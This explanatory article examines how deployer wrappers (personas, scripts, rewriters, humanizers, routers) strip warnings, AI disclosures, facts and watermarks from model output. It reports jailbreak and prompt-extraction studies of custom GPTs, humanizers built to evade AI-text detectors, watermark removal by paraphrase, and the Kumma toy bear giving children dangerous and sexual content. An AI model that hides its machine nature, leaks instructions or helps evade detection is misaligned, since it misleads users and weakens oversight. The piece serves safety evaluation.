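# When Wrappers Undo a Model's Safety Training: Model-Level and System-Level Safety

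## What is a wrapper, and how can it bring back behavior a model was trained to avoid?

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. People rarely use one on its own. The company behind a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot adds instructions before the user's question, trims or reformats the answer, and may have a second model edit the first one's text. The *system* is everything between the user's input and what the user receives. A *wrapper* is any part of the system, other than the model itself, that changes the model's input, its output or the order of its calls.

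The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that builds it into a product and offers it to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. (Confusingly, OpenAI uses "developer" for the customers who build on its models. Those customers are deployers in the sense just given.)

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add warnings, hedge when an answer may be wrong and say that they are machines. But users interact with a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. A wrapper can remove a warning without changing the model, often as a side effect of another goal, such as fitting the text on a phone screen. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, "describes the model, not the entire product", since memory, monitoring and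 policy enforcement also shape what users get. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the system more broadly, to include document retrieval, plug-ins and human operators.

### How developers train the behavior

Training of this kind starts from a written description of what the developer wants. For medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls for information rather than a definitive verdict, plus a short disclaimer or a recommendation to see a professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved answer explains the likely cause, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends consulting a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The bare diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation. The document ranks confident answers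 above hedged ones when they are right and below them when they are wrong, so hedging is better when an error is likely. Its honesty rules permit small talk ("how are you?") only where the user is unlikely to mistake the model for a human.

Turning such text into behavior takes further work, and different behaviors need different techniques. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used in GPT-5 for sensitive topics such as weapons, erotic content and private data. To create example answers, the researchers attach the written policy to a sensitive prompt and have a model respond. A second model discards answers that break the policy. The researchers then train on the original prompt, without the policy text, paired with an answer that passed.

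In the second stage, the model produces answers, and two scoring models grade each one between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is the product, r = h · s. For example, with invented scores, a full answer to a dangerous request might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that also offers safe alternatives might get a reward of 0.7. Over many rounds, the model shifts toward refusals that offer safe alternatives. The older method, which OpenAI used for o3, rewarded the correct choice between complying and refusing.

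Both scoring models take only the prompt and the model's final answer as input, so r does not depend on what a deployer's script later does to that answer.

Training gives a model tendencies, making some outputs likely and others rare for inputs similar to those in the training data. It does not add a lock, which would withhold text from the user unless a condition held. OpenAI gives several reasons why even these tendencies fall short of the written description of intended behavior. Training can lag behind that description, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new cases. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, which fully answered one prompt about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused another that asked for the same technical details in different words.

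Warnings vary in the same way. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on questions about 19 written mental-health cases, without any deployer's instructions. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional. The rate was 95% when the question was written in the voice of a patient or family member, and 66% when it was written in the voice of a clinician. The 85% may be somewhat high, because a language model did the counting. In a sample where that model found such advice in 85% of answers, human readers found it in 74%. But the gap between clinicians and everyone else appeared in all 41 models.

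Some of the tendencies are adjustable by design. The *Model Spec* sorts its rules by who may override them. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly forbid contributions to serious harm. A deployer can switch off the rule on medical disclaimers with an explicit instruction, but the deployer's users cannot. Context alone can override the rule on hedging, so a deployer who asks for a breezy, confident tone may also lose the hedges without asking for that.

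### The four places where a wrapper acts

In its simplest form the system is a chain of three steps:

S(x) = g(M(t(x)))

Here x is the user's input, t prepares it, M is the model and g processes the model's output. For a bare model, t and g leave the text unchanged, so S and M are the same. A test of the model measures how often M(x) meets some safety condition over a set of test inputs. But the user receives g(M(t(x))), so the rate that matters to them is how often that output meets the condition. The two rates can differ because t gives the model inputs unlike those in the test, or because g changes the text afterwards.

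The most familiar wrappers act before the model. The deployer writes instructions, assigns a persona, or inserts the user's words into a fixed *template*. OpenAI's software also acts before the model when it shortens a ChatGPT conversation that has grown too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. Such wrappers can have a large effect on trained behavior. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports a test that asked models about their expertise. With no persona, or with an explicit AI-assistant role, 99.8 to 99.9% of answers acknowledged being an AI, but under professional personas the figure fell to 36.2%. The failures were mostly omissions, since the questions did not ask outright whether a machine was answering, but they still left users without a disclosure.

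The clinician effect in *Curbside Chatbots* suggests a subtler version of this problem. A template that restates a patient's rambling message as a tidy clinical summary might move the model from the 95% group toward the 66% group. Nobody tested that directly, and the clinician questions differed from the others in both speaker and writing style, so it is hard to say which difference caused the effect.

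*Post-processing*, the g of the formula, is any change to the model's output before the user sees it. A script may strip formatting, cut the answer to a set length or paste it into a page layout. A *rewriter*, which can be a script or a second model, edits the wording. The model cannot compensate for any of these changes because, as the *Model Spec* states, it cannot know whether a separate end user exists or how its messages relate to what that person sees.

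A *scaffold* is a program that calls a model several times, splits a task among the calls or gives the model tools. In a scaffold, wrappers act between calls. With two calls, the formula becomes S(x) = g(M(t₂(x, M(t₁(x))))), where t₂ builds the second input from x and the first answer. For example, the first call might analyse a symptom and the second might write the reply. If the program passes on only two fields from the first answer, "likely cause" and "treatment", the second call doesn't receive any caution that appeared outside them. The second call may or may not produce a new warning, depending on its input.

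The last place is the choice of model. Many systems hold more than one model and use a rule, called a *router*, to choose which one answers, usually to save money or time. In the formula, M becomes M_k, with k depending on x. Flathers and colleagues found large differences between models. For questions in a patient's voice, GPT-5.5 recommended a professional in 100% of its answers and Mistral Small 4 in 62%. The use of explicit disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" varied far more. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. A deployer who switches suppliers can therefore lose a disclaimer even if every instruction and script stays the same.

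Most wrappers serve ordinary purposes, such as keeping a consistent tone, shortening answers, or producing output in a format that another program can read. Many also add safety measures. ChatGPT displays a general notice asking users to check important facts, whatever the model writes. The protective layers in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's survey include output filters, monitoring for abuse, and human approval before a model's tools take an action. A test of the bare model can therefore make the finished product look less safe than it is, as well as safer. A deployer who buys access to a model also does not automatically get everything that surrounds it in the developer's own product.

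### An invented example: the health app

Suppose the deployer of a health app notices that the model tends to end its answers with a line the app doesn't need, such as an offer to explain further. The deployer writes a short script that deletes the last sentence of every answer. The script doesn't mention medicine or safety.

Before launch, someone tests the model on 100 health questions. It advises seeing a doctor in 96 answers, which looks reassuring. In 90 of those 96, the advice is the last sentence, and the script deletes it. In the other 6 the advice comes earlier and survives. The remaining 4 answers had no warning to begin with. The user sees a warning in 6 answers out of 100:

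0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06

The numbers are invented, but the placement of the advice about doctors is realistic enough. OpenAI's approved answer on dizziness puts that advice in the final sentence. This script would cut it and end the answer with the tip about standing up slowly.

The 96% figure is correct, and the test was a fair test of the model, but the app's warning rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 96%. That rate depends on where in the text the warnings fall, which a test that only counts warnings does not record. If the model had put its warnings first, the same script would have left nearly all of them in place. A different script that added a fixed sentence about seeing a doctor to every reply would bring the app's rate to 100%, even if the model never gave a warning. Surveys of deployed chatbots would be needed to find out how often real products lose warnings by accident.

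### How wrapping differs from altered weights and from attacks

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Changing them produces a different model. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company Abliteration sells a version of GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, after removing the mechanisms behind refusals. In the formula's terms, Abliteration replaced M, so a safety test of its product might catch the change. The deployer of the health app left M unchanged, so a new safety test of the model would still give 96.

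Wrapping also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user chooses x to get output they know the safeguards are meant to block. The health app's user asks an ordinary question, loses the warning, and can't tell, because the app never shows the unedited answer. The deployer may not know either. Hostile wrappers also exist, and a deployer can strip warnings deliberately, but the output may look the same as when the warning is lost by accident.

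### Three kinds of safety property

A *safety property* is a stated condition that outputs must meet. The conditions come in three kinds, and wrappers threaten them in different ways.

A *required-content property* is a requirement that something be present, such as the health app's "Every answer to a medical question advises seeing a doctor." It must be worded exactly before anyone can measure it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025 and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to advise, so a suggestion to consult a physician did not count.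 The approved answer on dizziness fails under that definition but passes under the one behind the 85% in *Curbside Chatbots*. People can also disagree about whether an answer meets a fixed definition. When Flathers and colleagues asked two human readers whether each answer recommended a professional, the readers agreed on only 77% of answers.

A *forbidden-content property* requires that something be absent, as in "No answer to a child contains sexual roleplay." OpenAI lists romantic or sexualized roleplay among the subjects on which its models should take extra care with users under 18, along with self-harm, dangerous activities and disordered eating. "Extra care" is looser than a ban, so a deployer of a children's product would have to turn it into a definite condition before testing for it. The health app's script only removes text, so it is much less likely to break this kind of property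 than one that requires a warning. Proofs exist about which properties survive which kinds of processing.

An *information limit* bounds how much a recipient can learn about a given matter from the output. In one *Model Spec* example, a shop's customer-service assistant has private instructions that it must not repeat, paraphrase, or reveal in any other form that would let someone reconstruct them. Searching the output for particular words is a poor test here, because an answer can reveal a fact without using any of the instructions' wording. OpenAI notes that a refusal may reveal only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and that enough of those bits can add up to the whole text over a conversation. A filter that examines each answer separately could pass all of them.

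## What happens when a script or a second model rewrites the output?

The simplest kind of post-processing is a script that deletes set phrases. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used one in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, which tested how well detectors of AI text work as new models replace old ones. They had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. Some of the 91,953 usable rewrites opened with chatter such as "Here is a rewritten version:", so the researchers wrote a script that compared the start of each text with a fixed list of phrases and deleted any matches. The list included "Sure,", "Certainly," and "As an AI".

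When an opening matched, the script cut everything up to the first colon at the end of a line. If the first 200 characters held no such colon, it cut up to the first line break within them, and if there was no line break either, it left the text alone. This rule and a few similar ones edited 349 texts, or 0.4%. Nakajima and Mizuno don't report how many of those began with "As an AI", and it may have been very few. All 349 came from four of the 23 models, including 222 from Llama 3.1, so the same script can change some models' output much more than others'.

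The rule is sensible for a collection of abstracts but could do harm in a health app. Suppose an answer starts with "As an AI, I can't examine you, and chest pain like this needs a doctor today," and then continues on a new line. The opening is well under 200 characters, so the rule would delete both the AI disclosure and the medical advice.

Formatting changes can also alter facts. Another script in the same study standardised typography so that detectors could not tell human and AI texts apart by their quotation marks. It also converted superscripts to plain characters, which turned 10¹⁶ into 1016. This error hardly matters for training a detector, but a reader would see about a thousand instead of ten quadrillion.

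### When a second model does the rewriting

Anyone can work out from a script's rules what it will delete from a given text, but a second model has no such rules and may change any sentence. Nakajima and Mizuno had two people compare 80 rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the original abstracts. The readers' notes yielded 11 recurring patterns. Some rewrites dropped details or added claims about why the work mattered. One described a laboratory procedure that the original never mentioned, and another left out "weakly" when reporting an increase.

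The researchers did not count how often each pattern occurred, and only one of the two readers noted the missing hedges. The rewriting task was also rough, since each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points and then expanded them again. But a program did check the numbers in all the rewrites, and on average 75% to 90% of an abstract's numbers reappeared, depending on the model. The count is strict, so 0.37 rewritten as 37% counts as a loss. A standard automatic score of similarity in meaning still averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.11 for pairs of unrelated abstracts. A deployer who checks a rewriter only with such a score could miss many changed numbers.

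### Humanizers

A *humanizer* is a service that rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Some respectable companies offer one. Scribbr, a proofreading and citation service for students, offers both an *AI Humanizer* and an AI detector.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, trace the boom in humanizers to research showing that paraphrase defeats many AI-text detectors. Vendors market humanizers mainly to students who want to hand in AI-written essays. Marketers also use them to keep search engines from detecting that the blog posts they publish in bulk are AI-written. These customers mostly run the tool themselves, after the text has left the chatbot, but a humanizer can also be a wrapper inside a product. At the time of the study, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT,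 passed text to an outside humanizer.

Masrour and colleagues audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, reading several samples from each, and sorted them into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness. The best eight kept the tone and complexity of the original. Four made the writing worse but preserved its message. The other seven often distorted the meaning, and some inserted nonsense or citations to nonexistent works. Tools built on language models tended to stray further from the source than tools that only swapped in synonyms. One of the better tools occasionally added personal pronouns, which could make machine-generated text sound like a personal account.

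The audit was qualitative, so it gives no error rate. Its authors work for Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector and so has a commercial interest in how people see humanizers.

### Counting the altered facts

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, November 2026) supplied the missing counts. Its data came from a public leaderboard that runs humanizers on the same texts every month. The October round had 33 AI-written source texts, including essays, cover letters, business e-mails and news articles. Eleven commercial tools rewrote each one, giving 363 outputs.

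The researchers wrote a program that extracts numbers and dates, names, and quotations from a source text and looks for each in the rewrite. It compares numbers and dates by value, so $1.9 billion matches 1,900 million. It accepts a surname or an organisation's usual acronym in place of the full name. A quotation of three or more words must reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. The program counts any missing or different detail as altered.

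Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each tool altered something in 35% to 65% of those 20, with three tools at the low end and two at the high end. In the September round, which used different sources, the range was 19% to 50%.

Quotations fared worst by far, but only 6 of the 15 in the sources were statements by named people. The rest were things like sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which can be reworded without making a text false. So Wang and colleagues also counted changes to numbers and names alone. By that count, the tools altered between 11% and 58% of documents, and 10 of the 11 tools still altered at least 20%.

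The fluency tiers in *DAMAGE* did not predict these results well. HIX Bypass, from the bottom tier, changed a number or name in 2 of 19 documents, the fewest of any product. StealthGPT, from the top tier, did so in 10 of 19. The studies were nearly two years apart and the products may have changed, but text that reads well can evidently contain wrong numbers.

Wang and colleagues also ran an open rewriter, a model with 12 billion parameters that anyone can download, on AI-written versions of 92 passages from US federal agencies. They used four releases of it, compressed to different degrees. The prompt that comes with the model tells it to keep every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. It did much better than the commercial tools on numbers and names, and not on quotations:

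| Details altered | Numbers and dates | Names | Quoted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tools (lowest to highest) | 2 to 13 of 56 | 0 to 8 of 23 | 11 to 15 of 15 |
| Open rewriter (lowest to highest release) | 5 to 7 of 247 | 1 to 4 of 378 | 12 to 14 of 18 |

Most of the quoted passages in the federal texts were real statements by named people, so the rewording attributed words to them that they hadn't said. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve quotations, so a deployer who adds "keep all warnings" to a rewriter's prompt would have to test whether it works. Because the two rows come from different texts, we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the tools.

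The data do not settle whether the tools that best fool detectors also change the most facts. Across the 11 tools, the rank correlation between keeping details and passing as human was −0.46, which suggests a trade-off, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08. With so few tools, a moderate trade-off could go unnoticed. The four releases of the open rewriter barely differed on either measure. Choosing a less evasive tool doesn't guarantee faithful text, since the tool that fooled detectors least still altered 55% of its documents.

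The audit also used only twenty documents per tool, so the ranking could easily change. The confidence interval runs from 18% to 57% for the tools at 35%, and from 43% to 82% for those at 65%. Two AI systems checked the program's work, but no human did. The second system judged 26 of 31 reports of alterations correct, so perhaps one in six was a false alarm. Part of the disagreement was over exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years".

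The changes the program misses may matter more for safety. It does not count a dropped hedge, so "nearly 40%" can become "40%" undetected. It also does not check what a number refers to. In one rewrite, advice to rest two to three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. The program recorded no change because the number 2 also appeared elsewhere in the text.

### Accuracy after rewriting

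A model's accuracy score, like the health app's 96% warning rate, may no longer hold after a rewriter changes the answers. Suppose a test finds every number and name correct in 95 of a model's 100 answers, and a rewriter then alters a number or a name in 30 of the 100. If all 30 alterations introduce errors into correct answers, only 65 correct answers remain. If the rewriter only leaves numbers out, all 95 may still be correct, since an answer can be true without the missing number. The original score is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the rewritten answers against the facts.

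Comparing the rewrite with its source, as Wang and colleagues did, takes less work but catches only new errors, not those already in the source. A deployer who knows both the model's accuracy and the rewriter's alteration rate can at least work out the worst-case accuracy, here 95 − 30 = 65.

Hedges are harder to track. If an answer is likely to be wrong, OpenAI's rules rank it lower without a hedge, so a rewriter that deletes the hedge gives the user the lower-ranked version. An accuracy test might miss the deletion because it changes only how sure the answer sounds. None of the studies above measured how often rewriters delete hedges from a chatbot's answers.

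### Signs of machine authorship

Readers might learn that a machine wrote a text from a disclosure in the text, a detector that recognizes its style, or a hidden watermark.

An explicit statement of machine authorship is the easiest to lose. The script that deletes openings beginning "As an AI" removes one kind directly. Neither *DAMAGE* nor the November 2026 audit counted such statements, so the effect of humanizers on them is unknown. Few probably survive, since humanizers are meant to make text pass as human-written, but this is a guess. Any losses would be in addition to the disclosures that models under professional personas never make.

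Whether AI style is still detectable after a rewrite depends on the detector. In tests by Masrour and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 99.7% of AI-written essays before humanizing and 60.0% afterwards, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human texts. Pangram's own new detector still caught 98.3%. Nakajima and Mizuno later independently tested Pangram's commercial product on abstracts that people had written and models had rewritten. It wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 untouched human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026. A deployer who changes the rewriting model may therefore also change whether detectors can recognise the product's text as AI-written.

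Rewriting can even make AI text easier to detect. Wang and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On the federal passages, the open rewriter lowered the best detector's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86, but raised that of two widely used detectors that measure how predictable the wording is from about 0.55 to between 0.65 and 0.69. The AI drafts were deliberately stilted versions of human prose, so these results may not apply to ordinary chatbot answers.

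A text's content seems to be a steadier clue to its origin than its wording. In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a model reduce each text to its plain content, then ran a detector on both that and the full text. AUROC for spotting AI-generated content, humanized or not, rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

### Do watermarks survive?

A *watermark* in text is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Often two words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", and the model normally picks between them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how a secret key and the few preceding words can determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who holds the key can test whether the word choices fit it. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method, which it introduced to comply with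 the EU's AI Act. In an October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was extending its own marking to text in the EU.

Anthropic applies the watermark in the model, so text from a deployer's product starts out with it too. Whether the mark reaches the user depends on what the deployer does next. An older and simpler watermark makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At each word, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model leans toward green. Unmarked text should be about half green. For a text of n words with a green share of p, the detector computes

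z = 2(p − 0.5)√n

and reports a watermark if z is high enough. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, set the threshold at 4. With invented numbers, a 200-word answer that is 70% green scores 5.7 and passes the threshold. If a rewriter replaces enough words to bring the green share down to 58%, the score falls to 2.3 and the detector finds nothing. At 800 words, the same 58% would score 4.5, enough for detection. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments with a related watermark: paraphrase and translation both weakened it, and longer texts recovered some of the signal.

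Under the formula, z also falls when a deployer's script shortens an answer without rewriting any of it. Trimming the marked 200-word answer to its first 50 words lowers z to 2.8. Short answers on a phone screen may therefore be hard to identify because of their length alone. Anthropic notes that the problem is worse for factual answers, which leave fewer free choices between words.

Text watermarks mostly do poorly in tests where another model paraphrases the text. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 1,000 marked passages, and paraphrasing cut detection from 87.6% to 5.4%, barely above the 5% of unmarked text flagged at the same setting. Tamim and Khan found that one paraphrase removed the mark from 98.3% to 100% of the texts their detectors had recognised. Their result deserves less weight because the detectors had recognised only 17% to 30% of marked texts to begin with, and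 because they tested a public version of SynthID-Text rather than Google's own system. They also cite WaterPark, a much larger comparison from 2025, in which one paraphrase by ChatGPT pushed detection below 30% for all ten methods tested.

Newer watermarks vary in how well they survive paraphrasing. *VOW* (2026) reports detection below 10% after paraphrase, while *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for another. *PASA* (2026) ties the watermark to the meaning of the text instead of individual words, and it held up better than word-level watermarks. The most durable results come from *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), which tested three types of watermark. After three paraphrases in a row, detection scores on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as AUROC were still between 0.80 and 0.87. Summarising the text and expanding it again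 lowered the score for one type to 0.60.

Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, so its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the absence of a mark does not show that a person wrote the text. Google DeepMind (2024) described similar limits for SynthID-Text when it introduced the method, adding that translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

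A rewriter can also add a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies doing this deliberately, by having a model paraphrase an existing text and watermark its own wording. If Claude writes an answer and another company's watermarked model rewrites it, Anthropic's detector may find nothing while the other company's detector finds its own mark. A reader with access to the second detector would learn that a machine was involved, but not which model supplied the medical advice. If Claude thoroughly rewrites a person's text, the result will also carry Claude's mark, and Anthropic's detector cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing.

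## What have surveys of deployed chatbots and toys found?

The GPT Store offers hundreds of thousands of customised chatbots, which OpenAI calls custom GPTs, in addition to the writing assistants that use humanizers. A deployer builds one by writing instructions in ordinary language, which OpenAI's software places before every conversation. The deployer can also upload files for the chatbot to consult and connect it to outside services. The underlying model stays the same. None of these options edits a finished answer the way the health app's script did, so studies of the store mostly concern wrappers that act before the model answers.

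OpenAI reviews custom GPTs before publication, partly by machine and partly by hand. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) checked whether published GPTs follow three of the GPT Store's rules, which forbid chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", found 821 chatbots and got complete results for 782.

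For each chatbot, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five direct requests, without jailbreaks, to test the relevant rule. GPT-4o also judged the answers against a more detailed version of the rule, and a chatbot failed if any of its five answers broke it. The researchers had also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but three human readers barely agreed on which answers to the disguised requests broke a rule.

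By that standard, 459 of the 782 failed, or 58.7%. The rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those in the cybersecurity group. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many chatbots of each kind the searches returned, and it isn't an estimate for the whole store.

The judge model was tested on only 40 answers, all labelled by one person. It disagreed with that person once, which gives an accuracy of 0.975. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that really are violations with the share of real violations that the judge flags, was also 0.975 out of 1. With so few answers, the judge's true accuracy could be as low as 87%.

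Small errors also add up when one violation is enough to fail. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless answers, a chatbot that gave five harmless answers would still fail about 12% of the time:

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed for any reason, so false alarms affected at most that share of the group. The failure rates for romantic and academic chatbots are so high that a few false alarms would make little difference.

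### How much came from the base models?

Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same requests to ChatGPT, running first GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. These were the base models for custom GPTs at the time, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. The comparison worked for 688 of the 782 sets of requests:

| Which one broke the rule at least once | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
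| Both the custom chatbot and the base model | 348 | 348 |
| Neither | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom chatbot | 34 | 34 |
| Only the base model | 14 | 16 |

Of the 382 custom chatbots in this group that broke a rule, 348 (91%) did so on requests where GPT-4 broke it too. The custom chatbots failed 55.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4 on the same requests, so customization added only about three percentage points to the failure rate.

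This is the study's most important result, and it suggests that wrappers were not the main problem. Even when a deployer's instructions are innocent, the underlying model can cause a violation. One widely used chatbot, which its deployer advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. The researchers attribute this to the base model's general tendency to do academic tasks.

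The three-point increase is small but probably real. Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some disagreements would occur even without customization. But random variation should shift about as many chatbots in one direction as the other, and a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Three points may also understate the wrappers' effect. A chatbot that broke the rule in all five answers counts the same as a base model that broke it once, so the comparison can't detect an increase in frequency. Some romantic chatbots were affectionate in answer after answer, took on the persona of a partner, or inserted links to outside companion services. The base models did none of this on comparable requests.

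The romance rule also makes the base models look worse. OpenAI's version bans chatbots *dedicated* to companionship, but the judge's version also counted romantic role-play, so ChatGPT could fail by playing along once. ChatGPT isn't a bare model either. OpenAI puts its own wrappers around it, so the study compared two systems that share a model.

The researchers sent their evidence to OpenAI, which directed them to a public form for reporting chatbots one at a time. They found the form unworkable because they had hundreds to report. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots had disappeared from the store.

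### A random sample under attack

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, avoided the problem of search words by drawing a random 5% from a list of about 349,000 custom GPTs. Of the GPTs drawn, 14,904 were still available, and an automated tool tried seven kinds of attack on each. Some were general attempts to get past the safeguards, and others were attempts to obtain something specific, such as phishing messages or malicious code.

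More than 95% of the chatbots lacked adequate protection by the study's standard, and 31.4% failed all seven tests. Role-play attacks worked on 96.5%, and attempts to obtain phishing material worked on 91.2%. Even among the most popular 35% of chatbots, the failure rate on some attacks reached 99%.

These percentages are higher than the 58.7% in the other study, but they measure what an attacker can extract, and most people who use a recipe or homework chatbot never try. Because the sample was random, they represent the store as a whole better than the other study's figure does, though the hostile prompts make them less representative of ordinary use. No published study of the store appears to have combined a random sample with ordinary questions on this scale.

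Comparing custom chatbots with base models shows the effect of wrappers better than the rates alone do. Ogundoyin and colleagues ran the same attacks on eight OpenAI models without customization. These models were generally more secure than the custom chatbots but were still vulnerable to some attacks, including role-play and requests for malicious code. This fits the other study's finding that customization mostly worsens problems the models already have.

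About 92% of the chatbots revealed their deployer's private instructions, the kind of leak that the shop assistant in OpenAI's *Model Spec* must avoid. This weakness differs from the others because the wrapper adds the instructions, so a test of the model alone cannot measure it.

### Personas and disclosure

Neither study of the GPT Store counted how often a chatbot acknowledged being an AI. The best numbers still come from the laboratory test of professional personas, where the rate fell from over 99% to 36.2%. A custom GPT's instructions can contain this kind of persona, so deployed chatbots probably show a similar drop, but its size is unknown.

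A fall of more than 60 points is far larger than the three points that customization added to rule-breaking in the GPT Store. The difference between requiring a statement and forbidding content may explain part of the gap. A model can act as a homework helper without writing anyone's essay, but saying "I am an AI" conflicts directly with an instruction to speak as a neurosurgeon, and the model can follow that instruction by leaving the sentence out. If so, personas are more likely to make a model omit required statements than produce forbidden content. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and nobody has tested both effects side by side.

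Toys also have personas, which can send mixed signals. When asked whether God is real, Miko 3, a small robot with an animated face, called this "a human thing" and suggested that a human could answer better. A child might gather from this that Miko isn't human. But when a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would feel very sad.

### The Kumma bear

Those exchanges come from a test by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a toy-safety report every year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these reports to include toys with AI chatbots. The group bought four and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. The three were Miko 3; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to the xAI model of that name); and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy.

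The Kumma bear ran on GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a website. On GPT-4o, it said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags were likely to be in the home. On Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. The testers note that all the toys answered the same question differently at different times, so these answers are not a controlled comparison of the two models.

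Both models included warnings. The answer about knives advised asking an adult for help, and the answer about matches said they were for grown-ups and warned against playing with them alone. A safety test that only checked for a required mention of adults would have passed both answers. They failed because they contained forbidden content, information that a young child shouldn't get at all.

The worst failures came in long conversations. Early on, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence, although Kumma often gave some information before doing so. In sessions of ten minutes to an hour, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers hadn't raised. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions the way they did. Their test shows that Kumma could produce this content, but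 it doesn't measure how often a child would hear it.

PIRG's tests don't show whether FoloToy's wrapper caused this, because the testers talked only to the bear. Plain GPT-4o might have done the same, since OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Isolating the wrapper's effect would have required repeating the conversations with GPT-4o alone, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for custom GPTs. FoloToy's instructions may have made the model more permissive or less, or may have included too little information about its audience.

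Comparing the toys gives only weak evidence about the effect of their wrappers. Curio's rocket kept clear limits even in long conversations. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used an OpenAI model too. If so, its wrapper probably explains its better behavior. But the policy also lists Perplexity AI, and Curio doesn't state which models its toys use.

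Some of Miko 3's safety came from its short memory. It kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, except in a chat mode that remembered a few prompts at a time. In the formula, t passed on only the latest question. This makes the toy a duller companion, but it also prevents the gradual drift into adult subjects that occurred with Kumma.

Miko 3's speech software, another part of its wrapper, also caused a failure, which testers could see because the robot's screen shows the words it has recognised. The robot starts listening when someone says "Hey Miko", but the software sometimes transcribed the name as "CS GO", the title of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher told the robot to dance, the model received a question about dancing in that game and answered accordingly. This happened with several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to 5.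 Testing the model with typed questions would not have revealed the problem, because the model gave a reasonable answer to the text it received.

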